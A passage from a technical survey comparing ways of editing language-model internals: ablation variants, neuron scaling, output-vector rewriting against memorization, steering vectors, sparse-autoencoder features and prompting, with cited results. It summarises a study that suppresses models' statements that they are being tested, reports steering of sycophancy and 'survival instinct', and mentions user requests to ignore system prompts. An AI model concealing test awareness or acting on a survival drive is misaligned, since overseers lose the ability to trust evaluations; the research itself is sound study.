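a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(model with z set to a, unedited model)]

Here L measures how far the edited model's predictions are from the original ones. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better than the best constant. A random replacement causes, on average, the mean of the damage done by its possible values, and a mean cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. This argument does not apply to scaling, because α·z still depends on the input.

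For a rough comparison, suppose damage grows with the square of the distance between the old and new activation, at the same rate on every input. Let the neuron's activation have mean μ = 2 and standard deviation s = 1.5.

| Edit | Average squared change | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | μ² + s² | 6.25 |
| Resample ablation | 2s² | 4.5 |
| Mean ablation | s² | 2.25 |
| Scaling with α = 0.5 | 0.25·(μ² + s²) | 1.56 |

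Under this assumption, the mean is the best constant, and zero is much worse only if the neuron's average is far from zero relative to its spread. Real models depart from the assumption. Li and Janson tested the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Small on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as the mean, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero. They attribute all of the damage beyond that from the best constant to spoofing.

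In optimal ablation, Li and Janson fit the constant that replaces a unit's output to the same narrow task, so the constant can supply whatever the task always requires. A head that produces the same "a name comes next" signal on every prompt in the task would seem unimportant, because a constant can give that signal too. Optimal ablation is therefore a good measure of how much a unit's variation matters within a task, but a poor guide to the effect of scaling the unit down.

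*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, includes optimal ablation as an option. It starts each replacement constant at the component's average output and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate data no longer falls. Mean ablation needs only the average, so the gradient descent is hard to justify for a first look at thousands of neurons.

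The choice of replacement value matters less for some questions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between samples. Removing five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

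*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also compared zero and mean ablation, for units involved in grammar. The accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. As the paper describes it, mean ablation replaced each unit's value with a single average over all units in all layers. In the five models this average was within about 0.0001 of zero, which made the two edits practically the same, so the high correlations are weak evidence that the methods agree in general. A separate average for each unit could give a different result.

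The choice of replacement value matters most when an ablation covers nearly all of a model's components. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) first removed only the components that its method had identified as responsible for a prediction, and the results of zero, mean and resample ablation differed by at most seven points. When it instead kept those components and replaced all the others, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeros preserved the prediction more often because most of what a model writes at a position makes the predicted word less likely, and zeroing the other components removes that effect.

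*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of edit push a network's internal states outside their usual range, and argues that this may be harmless or misleading, depending on how the network behaves outside that range. Halving an activation of 5 in the example neuron gives 2.5, a value the neuron often takes on its own, but halving an activation of 1 gives 0.5, which it never takes. When an edit halves hundreds of neurons at once, the combination of values may be unusual even if each value is ordinary. Partial scaling reduces the risk of such unnatural states but does not remove it. In an extreme case, halving the critical units that Qin and colleagues located in Llama-3.3-70B was nearly harmless, while removing them broke the model.

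### Half strength and full removal in the citation study

Chen and colleagues tested both α = 0 (full removal) and α = 0.5 (halving) on the neurons they had selected for each field of a reference. The results of the two settings differed most for venues and titles. Full removal did worse than halving for venues (35.1% against 41.1%, with 41.2% unedited) but better for titles (82.8% against 76.5%, with 76.3% unedited).

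Chen and colleagues interpret the venue result as a sign that the 51 venue neurons are the right ones, but are spread so thinly across the layers that removing them completely looks like random disruption. The figures do not support the claim that these are the right neurons, because halving their activations left accuracy unchanged and removing them did not improve it. A simpler reading is that these neurons do not cause wrong venues, and that a weak edit does less harm than a strong one.

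Halving would then have been too weak for titles. It might lower the made-up title's score by slightly too little to change the choice made by greedy decoding, while removing the neurons entirely lowers it enough. The samples are too small to tell, because with at most 100 references per condition, chance alone could easily produce differences of this size between the two factors.

The study gives no general reason to prefer halving over full removal. When each field's own neurons were scaled, accuracy averaged 48.7% across the five fields with either method, about a point above the unedited model. Halving also affected the other fields nearly as much, changing their accuracy by an average of 2.7 points, up or down, compared with 3.3 for full removal. If side effects grew in proportion to the edit, halving would have caused only half as much change. Much of the change is therefore probably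 noise, or the result of greedy decoding taking a different path after any small edit.

### Holding neurons at a neutral average

A mean ablation depends on which text supplies the average, and one can choose that text to suit the behaviour. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied reasoning models that sometimes write, while thinking a task through, that they are probably being tested. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity differs between the sentences that say so and the rest of the same reasoning. For each selected neuron j, they set

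z_j ← m_j

where m_j is the neuron's average over the reasoning tokens outside those sentences. The edit covers the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer.

Scaling down moves a neuron further from its ordinary level if the neuron is already below it. Suppose a neuron averages 2 in ordinary reasoning and 0.5 while the model writes about being tested. Scaling by 0.5 would lower it to 0.25, whereas replacing its activation with its ordinary average would raise it to 2. If the neuron instead averaged 5 in those sentences, the replacement would lower it to 2. Neurons that become either more or less active can therefore be selected for replacement, but only those that become more active should be selected for scaling down.

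Mean ablation holds each neuron at its average activation on ordinary reasoning tokens, so the average change on those tokens is zero, but the neuron no longer responds to its input. A neuron that would have been at 4 on one token and 0 on the next is now at 2 on both, and any effect that depended on the difference is lost. Scaling by 0.5 would have kept the difference at half its size.

As a control, Feng and colleagues randomly drew the same number of neurons from the same layers, excluding those that ranked high on the original measure, and held each at its own average. This control matters more here than with scaling, because freezing many neurons could disturb a model regardless of what those neurons do. Statements about being tested became rare when the selected neurons were held fixed, but holding the random ones fixed had little effect on how often such statements appeared.

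One can also build this edit into the weights by setting column j of the down-projection to zero and adding the constant vector m_j·w_j to the block's output. This gives the same result as the hook.

### Changing the output vector permanently

Scaling a weight column changes the length of a neuron's output vector but not its direction, so the neuron's effects on all words shrink together. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) also change the direction in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, to stop a model from reproducing passages of its training text. They leave the neuron's activation unchanged and rewrite its output vector, w_j, so that it stops promoting one word of the passage, the target, but keeps its effect on other words as far as possible.

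The method works on w_j·u, the dot product with a word's stored vector that sets the neuron's direct effect on that word's score. It requests a change δ in this product for the target word and no change for any other word. OLMo-7B, the main model in the study, has about 50,000 words in its vocabulary but only 4,096 numbers in each output vector, so no vector can meet all these requests. The update is the closest fit in the least-squares sense:

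Δw_j = δ·(U Uᵀ)⁻¹·u_t

where u_t is the target word's vector and the columns of U are the vectors of all words. The target receives only a fraction c of the requested change:

c = u_tᵀ·(U Uᵀ)⁻¹·u_t

This fraction lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the word. To compensate, Hakimi and colleagues ask for far more than they need, namely that the neuron oppose the target 20 times as strongly as it now supports it. The neuron's contribution to the target's score then changes by a factor of

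1 − 21c

For that one word, the edit works like a scaling factor. The factor is 0.58 at c = 0.02, which is a mild suppression, and −3.2 at c = 0.2, which makes the neuron strongly oppose the word. It changes sign at c ≈ 0.048. The results fit this calculation. In a version that edits at only one position, all 28 passages with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of the 256 passages where it was at least 0.2. If a neuron already opposed the target, scaling it down would weaken that opposition, but this edit strengthens it.

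The full method therefore chooses which words of a passage to target by the predicted effect relative to the size of the weight change. Hakimi and colleagues tested it on 634 passages that OLMo-7B continues almost word for word for 20 tokens. They generated 21 continuations of each opening using greedy decoding, beam search (which follows several likely continuations in parallel) and sampling. They counted a passage as recoverable if any of the 21 came close to the original. They also measured how often the edit broke correct predictions of the same target words in other sentences. REVS, an earlier method, also edits output vectors, but it does so by lowering the target's rank among all words.

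| Edit | Vector updates per passage | Still recoverable | Correct uses of target words lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the same neurons | 5 | 71.92% | 4.65% |
| Output Vector Editing, up to 5 updates | 5 | 24.45% | 19.31% |
| Output Vector Editing, up to 20 updates | 19 | 2.05% | 53.34% |
| REVS | 376 | 32.02% | 4.06% |

Rewriting the vectors suppressed far more passages than zeroing them, but did more damage where the target words belonged. On random text, however, zeroing shifted the model's next-word probabilities about 3.5 times as much as the five-update edit did. This is expected, because zeroing removes the neuron's effect on every word, while rewriting concentrates on one. The comparison somewhat favours rewriting, because the method chose the neurons and positions for that kind of edit. Hakimi and colleagues did not try partial scaling.

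Permanent edits also accumulate. After 50 passages with up to five updates each, perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 1.3 from 16.6. After 100 passages it had risen by 53 on average, and by between 1.5 and 108 depending on the order of the edits. With REVS it rose by only 2.1, but 26% of the passages were still recoverable, compared with 3.7% with the other edits. A hook avoids this problem if it applies each edit only to the requests that need it.

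REVS left fewer passages recoverable in the other three models. With up to five updates, 90% of passages remained recoverable in OLMo-1B, 73% in SmolLM-360M and 58% in Llama 2 7B, compared with 36%, 14% and 14% for REVS. In Llama 2, however, REVS lowered accuracy on three general benchmarks by 4 to 9 points, while the five-update edit hardly changed it. Rewriting the vectors also had no advantage over zeroing them when the researchers edited at a single position in OLMo-1B, where 98.5% of passages remained recoverable after rewriting and 97.6% after zeroing.

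## Scaling down compared with steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to the residual stream while the model generates text. It can add something new to the stream, whereas scaling changes how much existing units add to it.

### Building a vector from contrasting prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, built such vectors from just two prompts. To make GPT-2 XL more affectionate, they ran it on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer in each run, and subtracted:

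v = h(Love) − h(Hate)

They then ran the model on the user's prompt and added c·v at the same layer, usually setting the strength c between 3 and 15. The unedited model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector, the best of three samples was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector from "Love" alone, without subtracting "Hate", did not work.

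The method adds the steering vector only at the first few tokens of the prompt. It edits one position for each token of the contrasting prompts, so a longer prompt pair means more edited positions. The edits affect later tokens through the stored keys and values.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) instead adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt. It also replaces the single pair with a dataset of two-option questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once by the other letter. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the two letters. Averaging over many questions removes much of what is specific to any one question. Building a vector this way took less than five minutes on one GPU and needed no training.

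Turner and colleagues found that their "Anger" minus "Calm" steering vector, at the strength that worked, was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream at the positions where it was added. After normalisation, the vector therefore made up about 90% of what the next layers received. Suppressing a neuron, by contrast, can change the stream by no more than the neuron's own contribution.

A random vector is the natural control for a steering vector. In GPT-2 XL, random vectors had little visible effect on the text, yet they shifted the next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did. A large shift in probabilities is therefore poor evidence that a vector steers the text towards anything in particular.

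### The two edits over four tokens

Suppose a neuron's activation z_j is 4, 0.1, 0 and 2 on four successive tokens, and its output vector is w_j. Scaling the activation by 0.25 adds (0.25 − 1)·z_j·w_j to the residual stream at each token. For comparison, the steering vector in this example adds −1.5·w_j at every token. All numbers in the table are multiples of w_j, and the remainder is the neuron's contribution plus the edit.

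| Activation | Scaling adds | Remainder | Vector adds | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.075 | 0.025 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Both edits remove the same amount on the fourth token. On the first token, where the neuron is most active, the vector removes only half as much as scaling does. On the second and third, the neuron contributes almost nothing, but the vector still subtracts 1.5, which pushes the stream in the opposite direction. Doubling the vector to match scaling on the first token would also double this unwanted push.

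No scaling factor affects the third token, where the neuron is inactive. Scaling selected neurons can change the residual stream only along the output vectors of those that are active. If nothing in the model is adding wedding-related information to the stream, scaling neurons up or down will not directly introduce the subject, but adding a steering vector can. When Turner and colleagues added a weddings vector at layer 6 of GPT-2 XL, over 90% of the continuations of one neutral prompt contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without it.

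Scaling also shrinks differences in the neuron's contribution between tokens, while a fixed vector preserves them. Before the edit, the contributions on the first and fourth tokens differ by 2. Scaling reduces this difference to 0.5, but the vector leaves it at 2 because it shifts both tokens equally. This matters if a later layer responds to how the signal varies from token to token. If the problem is instead a constant push in one direction, a vector can cancel it exactly, while scaling can only reduce it in proportion.

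Acting on every token does not always cause harm. A weak weddings vector, with a strength of 1 and applied only at the start of each sentence, changed the perplexity of GPT-2 XL by less than 1% on sentences unrelated to weddings. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each of these sentences raised it by 13%. On wedding-related sentences, the vector lowered perplexity by 12.5% and the added word lowered it by 11%. An edit at every token has more chances to interfere, which is the reason for gates that make the strength depend on the text.

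Like scaling, adding a fixed vector at every token is equivalent to changing the model's weights, in this case by adding a constant to a layer's output.

### One learned multiplier per activation vector

The example assumes that the right neuron is already known. Stoehr and colleagues trained multipliers and steering vectors for the same purpose and compared them. For each activation vector h they learned either a single number a or a whole vector v, and edited h in one of two ways:

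h ← (1 + β·a)·h

h ← h + β·v

The sign of β sets the direction of the edit. With a = −0.75, β = 1 multiplies the activation vector by 0.25 and β = −1 multiplies it by 1.75, so each value of a has to work for both scaling down and scaling up.

Training balanced three aims:

- **Effectiveness.** With β = 1 the correct answer should score higher than the wrong one, and with β = −1 it should score lower. The penalty is the number of points by which either comparison falls short.
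- **Faithfulness.** Other words should keep their probabilities. The penalty is the divergence between the edited and unedited distributions over all words.
- **Minimality.** Most of the learned numbers should be close to zero. The penalty is the sum of their absolute values.

The second aim partly conflicts with the first, because the divergence also includes the change in the two answer words, which the edit is meant to produce. Two adjustable weights and a required margin between the answers determine how much each aim counts.

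The researchers used two artificial tasks with one-token answers. In one, the prompt contains a false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:", and the model has to choose between "Berlin" and "Paris". In the other, the model has to complete "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to" with "Anne". They tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, which were small models even for 2024. The largest, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters.

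Stoehr and colleagues trained both kinds of edit with many combinations of settings and kept those that no other combination beat on both effectiveness and faithfulness. About half of these were multipliers and half were vectors. They conclude that the two methods perform comparably. A closer comparison on the capitals task, with one set of settings for all methods, is less favourable to multipliers. A score of 0 is perfect:

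| Edit | Training prompts | New prompts | Differently worded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multipliers | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Multipliers that depend on the input | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

A score of −1.57 could mean that the edit worked in one direction but the answer meant to lose still led by 1.57 points in the other. Vectors nearly always succeeded on new prompts with the same wording. The shared settings may have suited vectors better, since a penalty that is mild for them can be severe for multipliers.

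The third row shows a variant in which a learned function of the activation vector sets each multiplier. This variant did almost as well as the steering vectors, even though it still cannot add a new direction at the point where it acts. Much of the weakness of fixed multipliers on this task therefore seems to come from using the same factor for every prompt. The variant also has many more learned parameters than the fixed version, which may account for part of the gain.

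Multipliers require far fewer numbers than steering vectors. With one edit per layer and token, a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL needs 912 multipliers, while the equivalent vectors contain 1,459,200 numbers. Multipliers made up about 85% of the best trade-offs between effectiveness and minimality. This comparison favours them by design, because it counts individual numbers and each vector in this model has 1,600. Counting edited positions would be fairer.

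The multipliers are also easier to interpret than steering vectors. They strengthened activations on the correct answer's tokens and weakened them on the wrong answer's. When the researchers trained the vectors five times on one prompt, the vectors pointed in a different direction each time, although their lengths followed a similar pattern. Many different vectors can produce the same change, so the direction of a learned vector may be of little help in understanding how the model does the task.

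These multipliers scale entire activation vectors, so the results do not directly apply to neurons. Fixed multipliers are also tied to particular token positions, so they cannot be used as they are for prompts of a different length or for generating free text.

### Scaling neurons and scaling a subspace

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* tests edits on behaviours that develop over a whole answer. Wang and colleagues studied repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, where it adopts the user's opinion. In each of 23 models, they trained a sparse probe to select neurons associated with each behaviour. The probes selected 20 to 61 neurons for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy.

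They then edited the models at three levels. At the first, they multiplied the selected neurons' activations by a factor. At the second, they found the few directions along which these activations mainly vary, and added or subtracted a multiple s of the component in that subspace:

h ← h ± s·U·Uᵀh

where the columns of U are the directions. The third edit adds a single fixed direction, as a steering vector does.

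The subspace edit is a form of scaling, although it looks like addition. Subtracting 0.75 of the component along the subspace leaves a quarter of it, and nothing changes where the component is zero. The edit differs from scaling individual neurons because it treats them as a group. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 0, and the subspace is the direction in which both rise equally. The component along it is 1.5 for each neuron, so removing it entirely leaves 1.5 and −1.5. Scaling the neurons individually would have left the second at 0.

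Raising the strength of either the selected neurons or the subspace increased repetition in every model tested, so both affect repetition, and the neurons do more than signal that a loop has begun. At high strengths, repetition levelled off or fell slightly in several models. The experiment amplified repetition, so it is only indirect evidence that suppressing the same neurons would prevent loops.

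Sycophancy was easier to detect in the activations than to change. Wang and colleagues measured how well the selected activations separate sycophantic answers from others, and how much the behaviour responds to a small edit. On average, the separation was slightly better for sycophancy than for repetition (7.82 against 7.16), but the response was weaker (0.12 against 0.19). The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B had one of the best separations for sycophancy, 9.05, but a response of only 0.01, while Gemma 3 4B had a slightly lower separation, 8.42, and a response of 0.47. As with neurons that predict made-up answers, finding activations that predict sycophancy well did not guarantee that editing them would change it, whichever kind of edit was used.

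### Suppressing a behaviour with a negative vector

To suppress a behaviour, one subtracts the steering vector that would encourage it. Panickssery and colleagues did this with seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat. In one example, they asked the 7-billion-parameter model whether people should eat only dessert. It generated an answer calling this a great idea when they added a sycophancy vector, and an answer recommending a balanced diet when they subtracted it.

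They also measured the effect on 50 two-option questions per behaviour in the 13-billion-parameter model, and compared it with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to do the opposite. The scores are the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Unedited | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Prompt against it | Prompt and subtraction |
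|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Subtraction lowered the score more than the prompt did for five of the seven behaviours. The prompt did slightly better against survival instinct and a preference for short-term rewards (0.43, compared with 0.44 for subtraction). For refusal, the two together did much better than either alone. But adding the sycophancy vector did not make sycophancy more likely, so the vector's effect in this test was not proportional to its strength.

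The result for hallucination is larger than any that scaling H-neurons achieved on factual accuracy, but the test was easier. The model had to choose between a written answer that invents something and one that does not, which it can do without recalling the fact. The researchers also picked the layer by its effect on the held-out questions, which probably slightly overstates the effects.

When Panickssery and colleagues moved to open-ended questions, larger multipliers made the text visibly worse, so they restricted the range of multipliers. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, a later version of the *Activation Addition* paper, the vectors reduced toxicity but also made the text less fluent. In OPT, an older model from Meta, average toxicity fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Both changes were small in Llama 3, where toxicity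 fell from 0.114 to 0.108 and disfluency rose from 6.3 to 6.7.

### Vectors trained for suppression

The vectors so far are differences between activations, with no training to make them work as edits. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on pairs of answers, one that contains a concept and one that does not. With a positive strength, the edited model should prefer the answer with the concept. For the opposite case, they trained the same vector w with the edit

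h ← h − max(0, h·w)·w / ‖w‖²

which removes the component along w where it is positive and does nothing elsewhere. On the four example tokens, if the components were 4, 0.1, 0 and 2, this edit would subtract exactly those amounts. It behaves like scaling with a factor of 0, applied to a direction instead of a unit.

For the suppression test, however, they used ordinary subtraction with a fixed negative strength. They gave the models prompts that invite a concept and scored the responses from 0 to 2 on absence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. The table compares a written instruction to avoid the concept with two vectors, one trained by ordinary language modelling and one by the new method.

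| Model and layer | Prompt | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

Prompting scored best in every row. Steering vectors did worse at the later layer of both Gemma 2 models, though the concepts also differed between layers. The new training method helped only in the two larger models. The comparison does not measure how much the vectors suppressed the concepts, because it leaves out the unedited models.

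The ranking reverses when the user tries to override the instruction. Wu and colleagues tested 20 simple rules with requests that told the model to ignore its system prompt. In Gemma 3 12B, the score was 0.427 with the system prompt before the request, 0.171 with it after the request, and 0.870 with the newly trained vector. In the 27B model, the scores were 0.275, 0.135 and 0.734. Larger models follow instructions better, including instructions to ignore earlier ones. An edit inside the model is not part of the text, so a user cannot cancel it directly with another instruction. The same is true of scaling, but none of the experiments described here tested scaled neurons this way, and a user could still find wording that avoids activating the selected units.

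### Unrelated words after subtracting a concept

Subtracting a direction also raises the scores of words that point away from it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Steerling-8B, a diffusion model from Guide Labs that fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of always writing one token at a time. A built-in module has a learned vector for each of thousands of named concepts, so researchers don't need to estimate these vectors from contrasting prompts.

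Let e be the vector of the unwanted concept, scaled to length 1, and u a word's stored vector. Simple subtraction with strength s changes the word's score by

−s·(e·u)

Suppose e·u is 0.6 for "journal" and −0.4 for "breakpoints", and s is 5. Then "journal" loses 3 points as intended, but "breakpoints" gains 2. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept of academic and commercial publishing, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" also gained points this way, and they report that such words can dominate the text.

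Their remedy is a gate that ignores negative products:

−s·max(0, e·u)

Now "journal" still loses 3 points and "breakpoints" keeps the same score. The probability of "breakpoints" rises a little because probabilities must add up to 1, but it rises by the same proportion as that of every other untouched word. The full method also subtracts the concept's vector inside the network, at every layer from a chosen one onwards. The gate does not cover this subtraction, which may still promote some unrelated words. Madsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with one concept and do not report how common it is.

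The strength also has to be set for each concept, because some concepts' vectors affect word scores more than others. Steerling's developers divide a target effect by the largest change that the concept's vector, at length 1, can make to any word's score. If the target is 10 points, a concept that can raise its top word by 2 points gets a strength of 5, and one that can raise its top word by only 0.5 points gets 20.

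Scaling down a neuron also raises the scores of the words it was pushing down, but only up to a limit. For α between 0 and 1, the increase is largest at α = 0, where the direct push on those words is gone. In the four-token example, the fixed vector goes past this limit on the second and third tokens. The gate could also be applied to a neuron in the last layer by adjusting word scores directly, but that would be a different edit and would not work in the middle of the network, where a unit affects words through later layers.

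### Prompting and sparse autoencoder features

The most extensive comparison of steering methods with prompting uses *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark in which a model has to work a given concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. The subtitle of the paper states its main result, that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. The scores combine presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency, with the same harmonic mean as in the suppression test. Wu and colleagues report the following results for Gemma 2, with the layers in brackets:

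| Method | 2B (10) | 2B (20) | 9B (20) | 9B (31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Vector trained by their new method | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Average difference between activations | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

On AxBench, untrained difference vectors did far worse than prompting, although Panickssery and colleagues had found them competitive with it. The difference in tasks explains much of this discrepancy. In the earlier work, the vectors had to shift the model's choice between two given letters, while AxBench requires fluent text that follows an instruction and also includes something unrelated to it. The trained vector beat prompting in one of the four AxBench settings.

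The poor score of sparse autoencoders is surprising because the benchmark's concepts were labels for autoencoder features. One possible reason is that an automatic label describes the texts on which a feature is active, and a feature can be active on texts about apple trees without making the model write about them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call their work a partial rebuttal. They selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights. They also found evidence that features don't have to be very sparse (active on few tokens) to steer well. The original poor score therefore seems to be due at least as much to the choice of features as to the features themselves.

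A feature can be edited in several ways, and the difference matters for suppression. Scaling multiplies its activation f. Adding its direction d is ordinary steering. Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value k regardless of the input, which adds (k − f)·d to the model's vector. For feature activations of 4, 0.1, 0 and 2, the changes along d are:

| Edit | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
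| Scaling by 0.25 | −3 | −0.075 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Clamping to 0 | −4 | −0.1 | 0 | −2 |
| Clamping to 5 | +1 | +4.9 | +5 | +3 |
| Subtracting a fixed 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Clamping a feature to 0 suppresses it fully and has no effect on tokens where it is already inactive. Clamping it to a high value has the most effect where the feature is absent, which is useful for introducing a concept. AxBench mainly tests introducing concepts, so low scores on it are weak evidence against suppressing features. A model may need a feature to write about apple trees even if raising that feature isn't enough to make it do so.

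### Choosing between the edits

Scaling down suits a behaviour that comes from a few known units and appears only in some of the text. If no small set of units produces the behaviour, or if it has to be added, a steering vector is more suitable. Prompting is the first choice when an instruction is enough and nobody is trying to get around it, because it did better than vectors in most of these tests and needs no access to the model's activations.

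| Method | What it needs | What it edits | Cost | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling selected neurons | Labelled text and a way to rank neurons | Each neuron's output, in proportion to its activation | Almost none while the model runs, and none if built into the weights | The neurons only predict the behaviour, or they also do useful work |
| Learned multipliers | Prompts with a right and a wrong answer | The length and sign of whole activation vectors | Training by gradient descent | Fixed ones fit only prompts of one length; one factor affects everything in the vector |
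| Vector from contrasting prompts | From two prompts to several hundred pairs | The residual stream, by the same amount at each edited token | A few minutes to build, one addition per entry to use | Acts where the behaviour is absent; high strengths damage the text |
| Trained vector | 72 pairs of answers per concept in the tests of Wu and colleagues | The same as above | Training, and 72 to 168 trial runs to find good settings | Subtraction can promote unrelated words |
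| Scaling or clamping a feature | A trained sparse autoencoder and reliable labels | One learned direction, depending on the feature's activation | Running the autoencoder at every step | The label may not match the feature's effect on the text |
| Prompting | A written instruction | Only the input text | Extra tokens in every request | The user's text can override it |
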